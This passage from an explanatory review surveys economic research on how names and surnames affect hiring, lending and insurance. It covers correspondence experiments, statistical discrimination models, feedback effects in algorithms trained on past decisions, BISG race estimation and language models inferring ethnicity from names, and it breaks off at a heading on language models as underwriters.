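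Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last. A firm that undervalues Motts leaves good workers for its rivals, who should grow at its expense. They allowed for one exception, where every current and potential employer makes the same error.

A false belief about a group can also create a real skill gap. Suppose employers in the training example start out wrongly believing that only 30% of Motts have trained. They turn away Motts with unclear results, so only 40% of Motts train. With experience, employers raise their estimate to 40%, which is still below the tipping point. Their belief is now accurate, but their original error created the skill gap.

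### Fair decisions based on unfair records

An employer who ignores names can still pass on the effects of other people's use of them. Bohren, Hull and Imas use "direct discrimination" for unequal treatment of two people with the same application, and "systemic discrimination" for cases where the applications themselves differ because of direct discrimination elsewhere. They call the two combined "total discrimination".

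In the car-company experiment, an applicant who was turned down for a first job would have less experience to show when applying for a second. To estimate how much this mattered, the economists asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback led to an offer. The managers' answers were 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. The economists also found a median of eight local vacancies. As a rough illustration, if inexperienced applicants applied for all eight and each firm decided independently, about 70% of those with White names would get a first job, compared with 45% of those with Black names.

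Bohren, Hull and Imas found that total discrimination in the second round of hiring was nearly twice the direct discrimination. An ordinary correspondence experiment, which compares applicants with identical experience, would have missed almost half of the total. The systemic part was largest when the number of vacancies was moderate, because hardly anyone gets experience when there are very few vacancies and almost everyone eventually does when there are very many. The result depends on managers' survey answers and on assumptions about how people search for jobs, so the exact systemic share is less certain than the callback rates.

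In the second experiment in *Systemic Discrimination*, the economists had a language model write recommendation letters for identical résumés under male and female names. They asked 296 hiring managers to assess candidates for science and technology jobs. Some managers saw a female name with a letter written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed. These candidates did about as well as men with the same letter. But women with letters written for women scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on likelihood of hiring than women with letters written for men, and 0.43 lower on expected wage.

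The managers treated women fairly when the letters were the same, so almost all of the disadvantage came from the wording. This disadvantage would be hard to remove by looking for suspicious words, because the gap hardly changed when the economists controlled for how much each letter emphasised ability, leadership, independence and outstanding talent. The names in this experiment conveyed gender, but a surname could presumably affect a letter or a summary in the same way.

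How much discrimination a researcher finds depends on what the people being compared have in common. Bohren, Hull and Imas give a hypothetical example of a doctor who recommends cancer screening on the basis of a nurse's notes. Among patients with identical notes, the doctor slightly favours Black patients. Among patients who told the nurse the same things, the doctor slightly favours White patients, because the nurse described their histories in more serious language. Among patients who have cancer, White patients have a large advantage, because they know more about their relatives' illnesses. All three results are correct, and a researcher studying surnames must likewise choose whether to compare people with equal résumés, equal schooling or equal ability.

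An earlier injustice doesn't always affect later decisions. A manager who knows that Motts struggle to get internships might give less weight to the lack of one, so the later gap could be small. The gap would also be small if whatever the earlier decision-makers distorted had little influence on the later decision. Researchers can test this by comparing applications that are identical except for the name, then comparing applications that also differ in the ways the earlier step would have caused. If the gap is the same in both comparisons, the earlier step isn't contributing to it.

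### Training on past decisions

An algorithm trained on recruiters' past decisions can learn to use names as they did. Suppose a firm trains a model to predict which applicants its recruiters would have chosen, and the recruiters used the signal formula with γ at 0.5. The model will learn to rate a Mott five points below a Hale with the same score. If Motts later catch up and average 60, well-informed recruiters would drop the deduction, but the model would keep making it because it was trained on records from the earlier period. If the firm then adds the model's choices to the training data, the new records will seem to confirm the old pattern.

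In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) cite Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which systematically disadvantaged women, as an example of the danger of training on historical data. Deleting names may not be enough to prevent discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas note that an algorithm without access to a protected characteristic can still discriminate because of how people collected its data.

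To check whether a hiring model learned to use names from recruiters, a firm could train one model on recruiters' choices and another on employees' later performance, then compare how each treats the same application under different names. If only the first model gave weight to the name, the recruiters' habits would be the likely source. If both gave it equal weight, imitation of recruiters would be a less likely explanation, though managers' performance ratings can also be biased.

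The feedback loop is less direct for a general-purpose language model, which learns most of its associations from ordinary text and is usually not trained on the firm's records. Its decisions could reinforce the association between surnames and skill only if they entered later training data or changed what people write about those surnames.

### Learning only from those who get through

Training a model on real outcomes, such as job performance or loan repayment, avoids copying recruiters' decisions, but those outcomes are known only for people who were hired or given loans.

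In the earlier example, the employer believes that Motts average 40 when they really average 50, so with γ at 0.5 and a cutoff of 62, a Mott needs a score of 84 to get through instead of 74. Out of 1,000 Motts, about 8 would reach that score, compared with 45 if the employer had the right average. Motts who scored exactly 84 would have an average skill of 67, five points above the employer's estimate. The employer could discover its mistake by comparing the performance of the Motts who got through with its predictions, but it would have only a handful of people to compare.

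Employers can discover that they are overrating a name more easily than that they are underrating it. An employer who overrates Hales will hire many of them and see them perform worse than expected. An algorithm that learns only from the people it selected should therefore correct its overestimates faster than its underestimates, so the names it underrates will tend to stay underrated.

The most direct test is to accept a small random sample of people below the cutoff. If Motts in the sample do better than predicted and Hales don't, the algorithm has been underestimating Motts, and the mistake went unseen because the outcomes were missing. If both do as badly as predicted, the algorithm was right about them. This trial costs money, and a lender may be reluctant to lend to people it expects to default. A cheaper check is to compare the people who only just got through. If Motts in that group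 regularly outperform Hales, the standard for Motts is probably too high.

### Many firms using similar models

Aigner and Cain's exception, in which every employer makes the same mistake, was hard to imagine when each firm relied on its own recruiters, but it is easier to imagine if they all use similar software. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan developed a theory of how widespread use of the same algorithm could make the whole labour market work less well. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) describes their comparison with farming, where fields of nearly identical plants are all vulnerable to the same disease.

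When firms make independent mistakes, an applicant misjudged by one can try another. Suppose ten firms each reject 70% of Hales and 80% of Motts. If their decisions are independent, about 3% of Hales and 11% of Motts will be rejected by all ten. If the firms share a model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, all ten will reject 70% of Hales and 80% of Motts. The shared model shuts out far more people of both names. It also widens the gap between them slightly, from about 8 to 10 percentage points, although Motts go from being about four times as likely as Hales to be shut out to about 1.1 times as likely.

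Real firms fall between these extremes. Human recruiters partly agree on which applicants are weak, and firms that use the same model may give it different instructions or set different cutoffs. Firms also have vacancies to fill. If they all want the same people, those people can bargain for higher pay, and the firms that miss out must go further down the list. But if every firm's list is in the same order, the same applicants are always at the bottom.

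A shared model can also spread a bias that used to be confined to certain firms, or remove it. Bone and colleagues cite a large American correspondence experiment in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers. Suppose that two of ten firms penalise the surname Mott. A well-qualified Mott can still work at the other eight. If all ten adopt a model that penalises the name, Motts lose that option, but if they adopt one that ignores it, the two biased firms stop discriminating.

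Models may agree about applicants because they judge skills alike, so agreement alone doesn't show that shared models sustain inequality between surnames. Bone and colleagues separate agreement about demographics from agreement about skills by measuring how similarly models respond when only an applicant's demographic details change, and how similarly they rate applicants once those details are averaged out. In their tests on invented applicants, open models agreed more after post-training and shut out more people altogether. Much of the extra agreement probably came from skills and qualifications.

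Following real applicants across firms would provide stronger evidence. If the theory is right, applicants with a penalised surname should get fewer offers overall when local employers adopt the same model, even after applying more widely. If they find equally good jobs elsewhere, or if firms' systems disagree about them as often as human recruiters did, sharing a model doesn't explain their continuing disadvantage.

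## Field experiments that change only the name on a résumé

A surname can hold people back in the ways these models describe only if employers act on it. Correspondence experiments test whether they do. Most concern names that signal ethnicity, and they usually change the first name and surname together.

### Black and White names in the United States

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran their experiment in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. Employers responded to 9.65% of résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. White-sounding names therefore got 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a White-sounding name raised it by as much as eight more years of experience.

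Of the 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 produced no callbacks. In the other 220 cases, employers favoured the White applicants 111 times, favoured the Black applicants 46 times and treated the two groups equally 63 times. An employer who calls only one applicant is bound to favour one group, so the 111 employers who favoured White applicants were not necessarily prejudiced. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between 111 and 46, since the two numbers should be about equal if names made no difference.

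The gap was similar in both cities, and Bertrand and Mullainathan detected no variation across occupations or industries. Federal contractors, who face stricter rules on affirmative action, and employers who advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers treated Black names no better than other employers did. The economists acknowledged that they measured only callbacks and couldn't translate these into job offers or pay. They also noted that many Black Americans have less distinctive names than the ones on the résumés, and that many people find work through someone they know rather than through newspaper advertisements.

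An experiment that contacts each employer once can't show whether a few firms discriminate heavily or most firms discriminate a little. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies, starting in 2019. They chose up to 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county. Most vacancies received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. This gave them up to 1,000 applications per company, enough to estimate the gap in employer responses at each one.

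Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 points after controlling for the other details that varied between applications. Applicants with White names were about 9% more likely to be contacted. They needed about 4.0 applications per contact, compared with 4.3 for applicants with Black names.

In percentage points, this gap is two-thirds the size of the one in Boston and Chicago, but in relative terms it is less than a fifth as large (9% compared with 50%). This is partly because these companies contacted far more applicants overall. Kline and colleagues mention two other recent American experiments with gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, which amounted to 23% and 17% more callbacks for White applicants. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which Quillian and colleagues concluded that White applicants in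 recent American experiments typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. The 9% figure isn't good evidence that discrimination has declined since 2001, because the employers were so different, and very large firms may discriminate less than others.

The gap also varied widely between companies. Excluding variation due to chance, its standard deviation across companies was an estimated 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should wrongly include only about one company in a list that long. Car sales and services, general retailers and restaurants were over-represented among the 23. But the economists could not rule out that all 108 companies favoured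 White names at least slightly.

The names also indicated the applicant's sex. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap in response rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

The racial gap was smaller at more profitable companies, at federal contractors and at companies that handled callbacks centrally. The result for profits is what one would expect if discrimination makes firms miss out on good workers, though profitable firms may also have better personnel departments. The experiment in Boston and Chicago had a different result for federal contractors. Gaps were similar whichever outside supplier's software ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why companies differed.

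### Foreign names in Canada

Canada selects many of its immigrants for their education and experience, yet these immigrants often struggle to find suitable work. To investigate why, Oreopoulos (2011) sent 12,910 résumés in response to 3,225 job postings in Toronto and Montreal in 2008 and 2009. Employers usually received four résumés. The first had an English name, a Canadian degree and Canadian work experience. The second had a foreign name but the same kind of education and experience. The third had a foreign name and a foreign degree, and the fourth also had some or all of its work experience abroad. All the applicants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the descriptions of their past jobs were equivalent on average, whether the jobs were in Canada or abroad.

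The table shows the estimated callback rates for applicants who had studied and worked in Canada, so only the name suggested a foreign background.

| Type of name | Example | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | Emily Brown | about 16% |
| English first name, Chinese surname | Michelle Wang | 12.5% |
| Greek | Nicole Minsopoulos | 11.8% |
| Indian | Tara Singh | 11.5% |
| Chinese | Lei Li | 11.3% |
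| Pakistani | Hassan Khan | 11.0% |

Applicants like Michelle Wang are the most useful for studying surnames because they had English first names, as Emily Brown did, so their lower callback rate must come from the surname. Their rate also didn't differ significantly from that of applicants with fully Chinese names, so an English first name didn't detectably help. The Greek result is weaker evidence because it comes from 366 résumés that used only two names, and it is statistically significant only when the two cities are combined.

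Where applicants had worked mattered even more than their names. Those with Indian, Pakistani or Chinese names who had studied and worked only abroad had a callback rate of 5.9%, about half that of applicants with similar names and Canadian experience. A foreign degree alone made almost no difference. Employers evidently did not object to all foreign experience equally, since immigrants with English names who had studied and worked only in Britain had a rate of about 14%, which Oreopoulos could not distinguish from the rate for English-named Canadians.

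### Do employers infer skill from the name?

At the American car companies that Bohren, Hull and Imas tested, the racial gap was much smaller when applicants listed a relevant job, as the signal model predicts. Better credentials did not narrow the gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in Boston and Chicago. The stronger résumés there had almost a year more experience on average, fewer gaps in employment and more listed skills. They raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, so the racial gap was wider among the stronger applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan also ranked résumés by how well their features predicted a callback. On this ranking, Black applicants clearly benefited from a better résumé, with callback rates of 5.4% in the weaker half and 8.6% in the stronger half, but White applicants benefited more, with rates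 of 7.2% and 13.6%.

The evidence that better credentials widened the gap is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. On the first measure, a better résumé raised callback rates by 1.8 percentage points more for White applicants than for Black ones. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The safer conclusion is that better credentials did little to close the gap.

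The two experiments may have had different results because they added different kinds of information. The car companies were comparing applicants who had work experience with applicants who had none, whereas even the weaker résumés in Boston and Chicago listed more than seven years of experience on average. An employer who doubts whether someone can hold down a job learns a lot from a first year of work, but probably not much from an eighth.

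Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest another explanation for their result. Employers with a large pile of résumés may stop reading when they see a Black name, so they never learn about the applicant's skills. This would also explain why the gap was so similar across jobs, since employers sort through résumés in much the same way whatever the job. The habit might have started from a belief about skill, but better qualifications can't correct that belief if employers don't read them. The economists add that Black workers who notice how little employers reward their credentials may reasonably be less willing to train. In Coate and Loury's model, this response keeps the stereotype going.

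When Oreopoulos discussed the results with recruiters, they justified the behaviour by citing concerns about language skills. To test this, he listed fluency in English, French and the applicant's mother tongue on some of the résumés. This did not narrow the gap, and neither did experience at a multinational firm, a degree from a highly selective university or active extracurricular interests. Oreopoulos concludes that employers do not fully consider information that should ease their concerns, and suggests that unconscious stereotypes may be partly why. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, points out that employers could check an applicant's English cheaply with a phone call.

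The language test isn't conclusive, because anyone can write "fluent in English" on a résumé and a sceptical recruiter may ignore it. Canadian schooling and work experience are harder to dismiss. Applicants with both were probably born in Canada or had lived there for years, yet employers still called those with Asian names less often.

If employers use names to guess at communication skills, names should matter most in jobs that depend on those skills. Consistent with this, the Delhi experiment found a caste gap for call-centre jobs but no evidence of one for software jobs, and Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in industries where workers deal with people a lot. But employers who expect their customers to be prejudiced would behave in the same way, which is the explanation Kline and colleagues mention. Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, found that the racial gap was no larger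 in jobs that required communication skills.

### Heckman's objection

The economist James Heckman raised a different problem, which remains even if the résumés are perfectly matched. Employers may believe that two groups have the same average skill but that skill varies more in one of them. An experiment could then find discrimination in either direction, depending on how good its résumés are.

Suppose an employer wants people with a skill of at least 70. The employer thinks that Hales and Motts with the same résumé are equally skilled on average, but that skill varies more among the Hales, with a standard deviation of 10, than among the Motts, with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows what share of each group the employer expects to meet that standard.

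| Average skill suggested by the résumé | Hales who reach 70 | Motts who reach 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 2% |
| 80 | 84% | 98% |

If the employer calls the people most likely to reach 70, Hales will do better than Motts in an experiment with weak résumés and worse in one with strong résumés. In both cases the employer treats individuals differently because of their names, but neither result would show that the employer dislikes the group that does worse or thinks it less able on average.

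An experiment that includes both weak and strong résumés offers a partial check. In the example, a better résumé improves the Motts' chances far more than the Hales' because the Motts vary less. In Boston and Chicago, a better résumé raised callbacks less for Black names than for White names. By Heckman's logic, this suggests that employers thought Black applicants varied more. With callback rates below 10%, most of these résumés were presumably below the employers' bar, where more variation is an advantage. The objection would mean that the experiment understated how much less employers thought of Black applicants on average. This inference shouldn't carry much weight, because the difference in how much a better résumé helped each group is itself uncertain.

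### Race or class

The names in these experiments differ in class as well as race. Among girls born in Massachusetts with the White names Bertrand and Mullainathan used, 92% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of those with the Black names. Kline and colleagues cite research by Fryer and Levitt and by Gaddis on how family background also varies between names within a race.

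If employers react to class, names given by better-educated mothers should get more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. In Boston and Chicago, they tended to get slightly fewer in all four groups, though the tendency was not statistically significant in any. For instance, 77% of the mothers of girls called Aisha had finished high school, compared with 31% for Latonya, but 2.2% of Aisha's applications got callbacks, compared with 9.1% of Latonya's. Each group had nine names, with only about 70 résumés for each male name and 200 for each female name, so much of the variation between names could be chance.

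The economists also assigned addresses at random, and applicants from wealthier or more educated neighbourhoods got more callbacks. If employers avoided Black names mainly because they suggested a poor background, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than White ones, but it did not.

Kline and colleagues used more names and detected no differences in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex, or between surnames of the same race. They take this as a sign that the names mainly conveyed race and gender. But their test could easily have missed small differences. Each of the 76 first names appeared on about 1,100 applications, so chance alone would typically shift a single name's contact rate by more than a percentage point.

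None of these comparisons would detect an impression of class that all Black-sounding names convey equally. In the survey by Crabtree and colleagues, respondents tended to place people with Black names in a lower class. An employer with that impression might treat Keisha and Kenya alike and both worse than Emily, so comparing names within a race would show no class effect even though class was part of the employer's reasoning. This would still be racial discrimination, because the employer would be inferring class from race.

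Some employers may also overlook a name or not associate it with a race, in which case the experiment will understate how much they would react to an applicant whose race they knew. In the Chicago street survey, about 90% or more of respondents recognised each of the Black names as Black, but only about two-thirds recognised Neil and Brendan as White.

### Surnames that signal class or caste

Few experiments isolate what a surname conveys about class or caste, though the Delhi experiment comes close. Rivera and Tilcsik could have isolated this by sending American law firms the same résumé, with sailing listed on it, under both the surnames Cabot and Clark.

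The surname comparison by Kline and colleagues provides little evidence about elite surnames, because they chose surnames that signalled race and occurred at least 10,000 times in the US census. Many elite surnames are much rarer.

The best-known claim that an impressive surname helps a career came from observational data. *It Pays to Be Herr Kaiser* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2013) studied 222,924 people on Xing, a German professional networking site. Their odds of being a manager instead of an ordinary employee were 12.5% higher if they had a noble-sounding surname, such as Kaiser (emperor), König (king) or Fürst (prince), than if they had another surname, such as Koch (cook) or Bauer (farmer).

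German surnames such as König ("king") don't indicate noble descent. Some started as a joke about a boastful ancestor, and others came from a title won in a shooting contest or from working for an aristocrat. The finding was surprising because König doesn't indicate a family's social position, as Errázuriz does in Chile, so any advantage would seem to come from the word itself. Silberzahn and Uhlmann suggested that Germans, who usually address colleagues by surname, might come to associate Herr König with high status after calling him "king" every day.

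The psychologist Uri Simonsohn doubted this and asked for the data. The authors reran their original analysis and got the same result, but the comparison had a flaw. They had taken most of their surnames from the 100 most common in Germany, but included noble-sounding ones even if they were rarer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Surnames Not Linked to Career Status After All* (2014), the database overstated the share of people with less common surnames, which skewed the results. The original analysis had controlled for each surname's length and readability, but not for how common it was in the German population.

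The effect disappeared when Simonsohn compared noble-sounding surnames with equally common ones. About 12% of people called Kaiser were managers, compared with 13% of people with equally common surnames. In *Matched-names analysis reveals no evidence of name-meaning effects* (2014), Silberzahn, Simonsohn and Uhlmann concluded that the original pattern was more likely due to how common the surnames were and should not be read as evidence that names affect careers.

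In *Many hands make tight work* (2015), Silberzahn and Uhlmann called Simonsohn's method better than their own and described having to correct a finding that newspapers around the world had reported. They later gave 29 research teams the same data on whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

The German case shows why researchers should compare surnames that are equally common. It leaves open whether real elite surnames help, because Kaiser and König were never elite surnames.

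### Names that are hard to pronounce

Unfamiliar names can also be harder to say and remember. For *How Do You Say Your Name?*, Ge and Wu (2024) collected the CVs of 1,510 economics PhD job candidates from 96 leading programmes. They measured the difficulty of each name in three ways. They used an algorithm to score how unusual its combinations of letters and sounds were for an English speaker, timed ten assistants reading it, and asked three people to judge whether it was difficult.

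Candidates whose names scored one standard deviation higher on the algorithm's scale were 3 percentage points less likely to get an academic job. Those whose names the raters judged difficult were 11.6 points less likely. Both figures adjust for publications, PhD programme, the region of the candidate's first degree and the length of the name. The algorithm's score had almost no association with getting a tenure-track job, but candidates whose names took longer to read were less likely to get one. These results are observational, so candidates with difficult names may have differed in ways their CVs didn't show, such as their spoken English or where they wanted to live.

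To get around this problem, Ge and Wu reanalysed the experiments by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Oreopoulos, which had assigned names at random. The correlation between difficulty and callbacks was −0.49 among the 18 Black first names in the American experiment and −0.59 among the 24 Indian, Pakistani and Chinese names in the Canadian one. The table shows how much lower the callback rate was for each group than for applicants with White or English names, before and after controlling for difficulty.

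| Names | Gap in callbacks (points) | Gap after controlling for difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, United States | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Indian, Canada | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Pakistani, Canada | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Chinese, Canada | 4.1 | 3.8 |

On these figures, difficulty accounts for about 44% of the gap for Black names and between 7% and 22% of the gap for the others. Difficulty mattered mainly for applicants with weaker résumés. Ge and Wu suggest that an unfamiliar name takes mental effort to process, and that recruiters make this effort only for promising candidates. If so, some of the disadvantage doesn't come from beliefs about the group's skill or from dislike of the group.

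The size of this share is uncertain, especially for Black names. The White names in the American experiment were all easy to pronounce, so the estimate relies mostly on differences among 18 Black names. The algorithm also measures how unusual a name's letters and sounds are, which isn't quite the same as difficulty. It rates Keisha one and a half standard deviations above average and Lakisha more than two, though few Americans would struggle to say either. Employers might have reacted to another feature of these names, such as a stronger association with being Black, although nearly everyone in the Chicago street survey identified both the easy and the difficult names as Black. In the Canadian data, the effect of difficulty was no longer statistically significant once Ge and Wu controlled for gender, name length and the rest of the résumé.

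An experiment could settle much of this by including White names that are hard to pronounce. Ge and Wu mention the Polish surnames Nowak and Przybyłko, of which Przybyłko is harder to pronounce. If employers called back applicants named Przybyłko less often than applicants named Nowak with the same first name and résumé, neither race nor national origin would explain the difference, provided the two surnames were equally common.

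## Names in lending and insurance

A lender usually knows more about an applicant than an employer does. Credit scores, incomes and debts have some record of predicting repayment, so in the signal model a lender should give a name less weight. But many loans begin with an e-mail, which the recipient can ignore before seeing most of that information.

### E-mails to mortgage officers

Hanson, Hawley and colleagues tested this stage in 2012 by e-mailing 5,181 American mortgage loan originators (*Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, 2016). Loan originators are licensed salespeople who advise borrowers and help them apply but don't approve the loans. Each received two inquiries, sent a week apart, from fictitious men with names such as Ethan Schmitt or DaQuan Booker. The e-mails mentioned a high credit score (700 to 750), a low one (600 to 650) or none.

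Officers replied to 68.3% of e-mails sent under White names and 65.7% of those sent under Black names, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Among officers who heard from one man of each race, 17.9% replied only to the man with the White name and 16.1% replied only to the man with the Black name. Most of these one-sided replies evidently had nothing to do with race. The difference between the two rates is 1.8 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.

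A high credit score raised the reply rate by 3.7 percentage points compared with a low one, and the two groups' scores were 100 points apart on average. Hanson and colleagues therefore equate having a Black name with a credit score 71 points lower. This figure is the ratio of two small effects, so a small change in either can shift it a lot. Comparing replies from the same officer gives net differences of 1.8 percentage points for race and 4.0 for credit, which imply about 45 credit-score points instead.

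Some officers received e-mails from two men with different credit scores. When the White man had the high score, officers favoured him by a net 10.2 points. When the Black man had it, they favoured him by only 7.1. The economists suggest that discrimination grows with the difference in credit, which might mean that officers were guessing from group averages. A constant penalty for Black names explains the figures just as well. If a high score adds 8.66 points and a Black name subtracts 1.55, the results should be 10.21 and 7.11, which is what the experiment found. The net gap was also about 1.6 points when both men were in the same credit category, although that result alone isn't statistically significant.

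Across all the e-mails, the racial gap was 0.7 points for men with high scores, 2.5 for men who gave no score and 4.8 for men with low scores. Under the signal model, any score should narrow the gap, but only a high score did. The difference between 0.7 and 4.8 is uncertain, but audits of language models have found a similar pattern.

Officers were also more likely to send a follow-up message to men with White names (6.9%) than to men with Black names (5.2%). When an officer had answered both men, reviewers compared the two replies without seeing the names. They preferred the reply to the White man in 22.7% of cases, the reply to the Black man in 20.0%, and neither in the rest.

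A lender's reply doesn't guarantee a loan, and it may not even be a good sign for the borrower. In a follow-up, Hanson, Hawley and Martin matched lenders' behaviour in the experiment to records of real loans. A lender's overall preference for White names was unrelated to its Black borrowers' chances of getting a high-cost loan. But those borrowers were more likely to get one if the lender had been more responsive to Black names. Perhaps lenders that specialise in expensive loans are keen to answer everybody.

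### Officers who share the borrower's background

The mortgage experiment identifies who wrote the e-mail but uses little information about who read it. *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, 2016) uses information about both borrowers and lenders. Its data come from the 1999 to 2005 records of a large state-owned Indian bank, which include the religion and official caste of 2.9 million borrowers and 4,270 branch heads.

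The bank rotates its branch heads to prevent corruption, typically after about two years, and never posts them to their home town. This lets the economists compare lending to the same group at the same branch before and after the head changes. If a Muslim replaces a Hindu and lending to Muslims then rises more than at nearby branches, the new head's background is the likely reason. Lending to a group showed no unusual trend before a change of head, so the bank wasn't sending heads to places where their own group was already borrowing more.

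New lending to a group rose by 6.5% when the branch head belonged to it. Borrowers from the branch head's group were also 0.6 percentage points less likely to be more than 60 days late a year later, compared with an average late rate of 8.6%. Favouritism could explain the extra lending, but it should have led to worse loans. These borrowers also put up about four rupees less collateral for every 100 rupees they owed.

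Fisman and colleagues think a shared background helps a loan officer judge borrowers or get them to repay. Loan sizes varied more within the officer's own group, as one would expect if the officer could better tell good risks from bad ones in that group. Borrowers from the group also continued to repay better after the officer had left, so officers weren't hiding bad loans by issuing new ones to cover them.

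The effect was at least as strong at branches with no other formal lender in the district. This makes it less likely that good borrowers were switching banks to deal with an officer from their own group. The economists acknowledge that they can't rule out every kind of favouritism, since their test detects only favouritism that leaves the officer worse off. The average also gives small groups as much weight as large ones. Weighting by the number of borrowers roughly halves the effect on lending.

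As a check, the economists used surnames instead of the bank's categories to assign people to the four traditional Hindu orders. They could do this for about 503,000 borrowers and 1,689 officers, and lending was again higher when the officer and borrower belonged to the same order. A surname can therefore stand for something useful to a lender, but a surname that helps one officer understand a borrower might not help another.

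Members of a small group rarely meet a loan officer from their own group, so they will have worse repayment records than equally reliable members of a large group. A credit-scoring model that doesn't account for who the officer was will rate them as less reliable. Fisman and colleagues point out that lenders would then charge minorities more because of a gap that came from how borrowers were matched with officers.

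### Estimating race from a surname and an address

To find out whether a lender treats groups differently, someone has to know which borrowers belong to which group. American mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race, but the law generally forbids lenders to ask when the loan is for something else, such as a car. Regulators and lenders get around this by estimating race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The method starts with the racial make-up of everyone with the borrower's surname, according to the census, and adjusts it for where the borrower lives:

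P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The last term is the share of all Americans of that race who live in the area. The symbol ∝ means that the results for the different races must be scaled to add up to 1.

Hanson and colleagues took surnames from the 2000 census, which recorded 99,294 Americans called Banks, 54% of them Black. That is about 53,600 Black people and 45,700 others. Suppose 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 other Americans live in a particular neighbourhood. We would expect about 2.14 Black people called Banks to live there (53,600 × 4/100,000) and about 0.46 other people called Banks (45,700 × 1/100,000). The probability that a Banks from this neighbourhood is Black is therefore 2.14 / (2.14 + 0.46), or about 82%.

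The table repeats the calculation for two more surnames, and for a second neighbourhood where the proportions are reversed.

| Surname | Probability of being Black, from the surname alone | In the first neighbourhood | In the second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 90% | 97% | 69% |
| Booker | 66% | 89% | 33% |
| Banks | 54% | 82% | 23% |

A regulator can then compare the interest rates of borrowers who are probably Black with those of borrowers who are probably White. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice used such estimates in a case against Ally, a large car lender. They alleged that its system had let dealers charge Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers more, and Ally agreed to pay $98 million. Lenders run the same calculation on their own loans to find such gaps before a regulator does. A lender that wanted to discriminate could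 make the same estimates before setting its interest rates.

BISG makes many mistakes about individuals. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested it on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had stated their own race, using equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters in each state. In Florida, BISG correctly classified 68.2% of voters overall, but only 48.8% of Black voters, compared with 86.8% of White voters. The test is somewhat harsh because it located voters only by county, and more precise locations should improve accuracy. Accuracy is also higher in samples that are mostly White, and it was 84.5% for a random sample of local politicians, about 65% of whom were White.

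If the errors were random, they would mostly make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender charges Black borrowers 0.30 percentage points more than White ones. If 75% of the people the method labels Black are Black, and 10% of those it labels White are also Black, the measured gap will be 0.30 × (0.75 − 0.10), or about 0.20 points.

But Dasanaike cites research by Argyle and Barber showing that BISG is most likely to mistake members of minorities for White if they live in wealthy, educated neighbourhoods. The people it correctly labels Black will then be poorer than Black borrowers in general. If the regulator doesn't fully account for income and credit, part of the measured gap will reflect poverty instead of unequal treatment, and the estimate could be too high. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Greengard and Gelman,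 whom Dasanaike also cites, found that this is false in ways that distort the results for minorities.

Language models infer race more accurately than BISG. Without task-specific training or addresses, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the race of 82.8% of the Florida voters from their full names. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% when it had only surnames, so first names helped considerably. Removing the race field from a loan application but leaving the name therefore does not hide the applicant's race from a model like this one.

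### Car insurance quotes

Insurers set prices by computer, and anyone can request a quote, so journalists can test whether changing the name changes the price. In January 2018 the British newspaper *The Sun* requested car insurance quotes under the names John Smith and Mohammed Ali, keeping the other details the same. In one case Admiral, a large insurer, quoted Mohammed Ali about £900 more. Admiral denied setting prices by race.

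A single pair of quotes, one for John Smith and one for Mohammed Ali, is weak evidence that an insurer prices by name. An insurer's price can change from one request to the next, and a second request with the same car and address but a different driver may look like fraud. A better test would request many quotes under each name, in random order over several days, and include pairs with the same name. If prices differed as much between two quotes for John Smith as between quotes for John Smith and Mohammed Ali, the name wouldn't be the cause.

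In 2022 Citizens Advice, a British charity, reported that people of colour who had come to it for help with debt were paying about £250 a year more for car insurance than its White clients. It also collected test quotes, which were at least £280 higher in areas where most residents were people of colour. Crime, accidents and deprivation did not explain the difference. The insurers' trade association replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices. Even if that is true, postcodes could still produce the gap, because an address carries some of the same information about ethnicity as a surname. Removing names from the pricing system would not remove a gap that comes from postcodes.

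### Language models as underwriters

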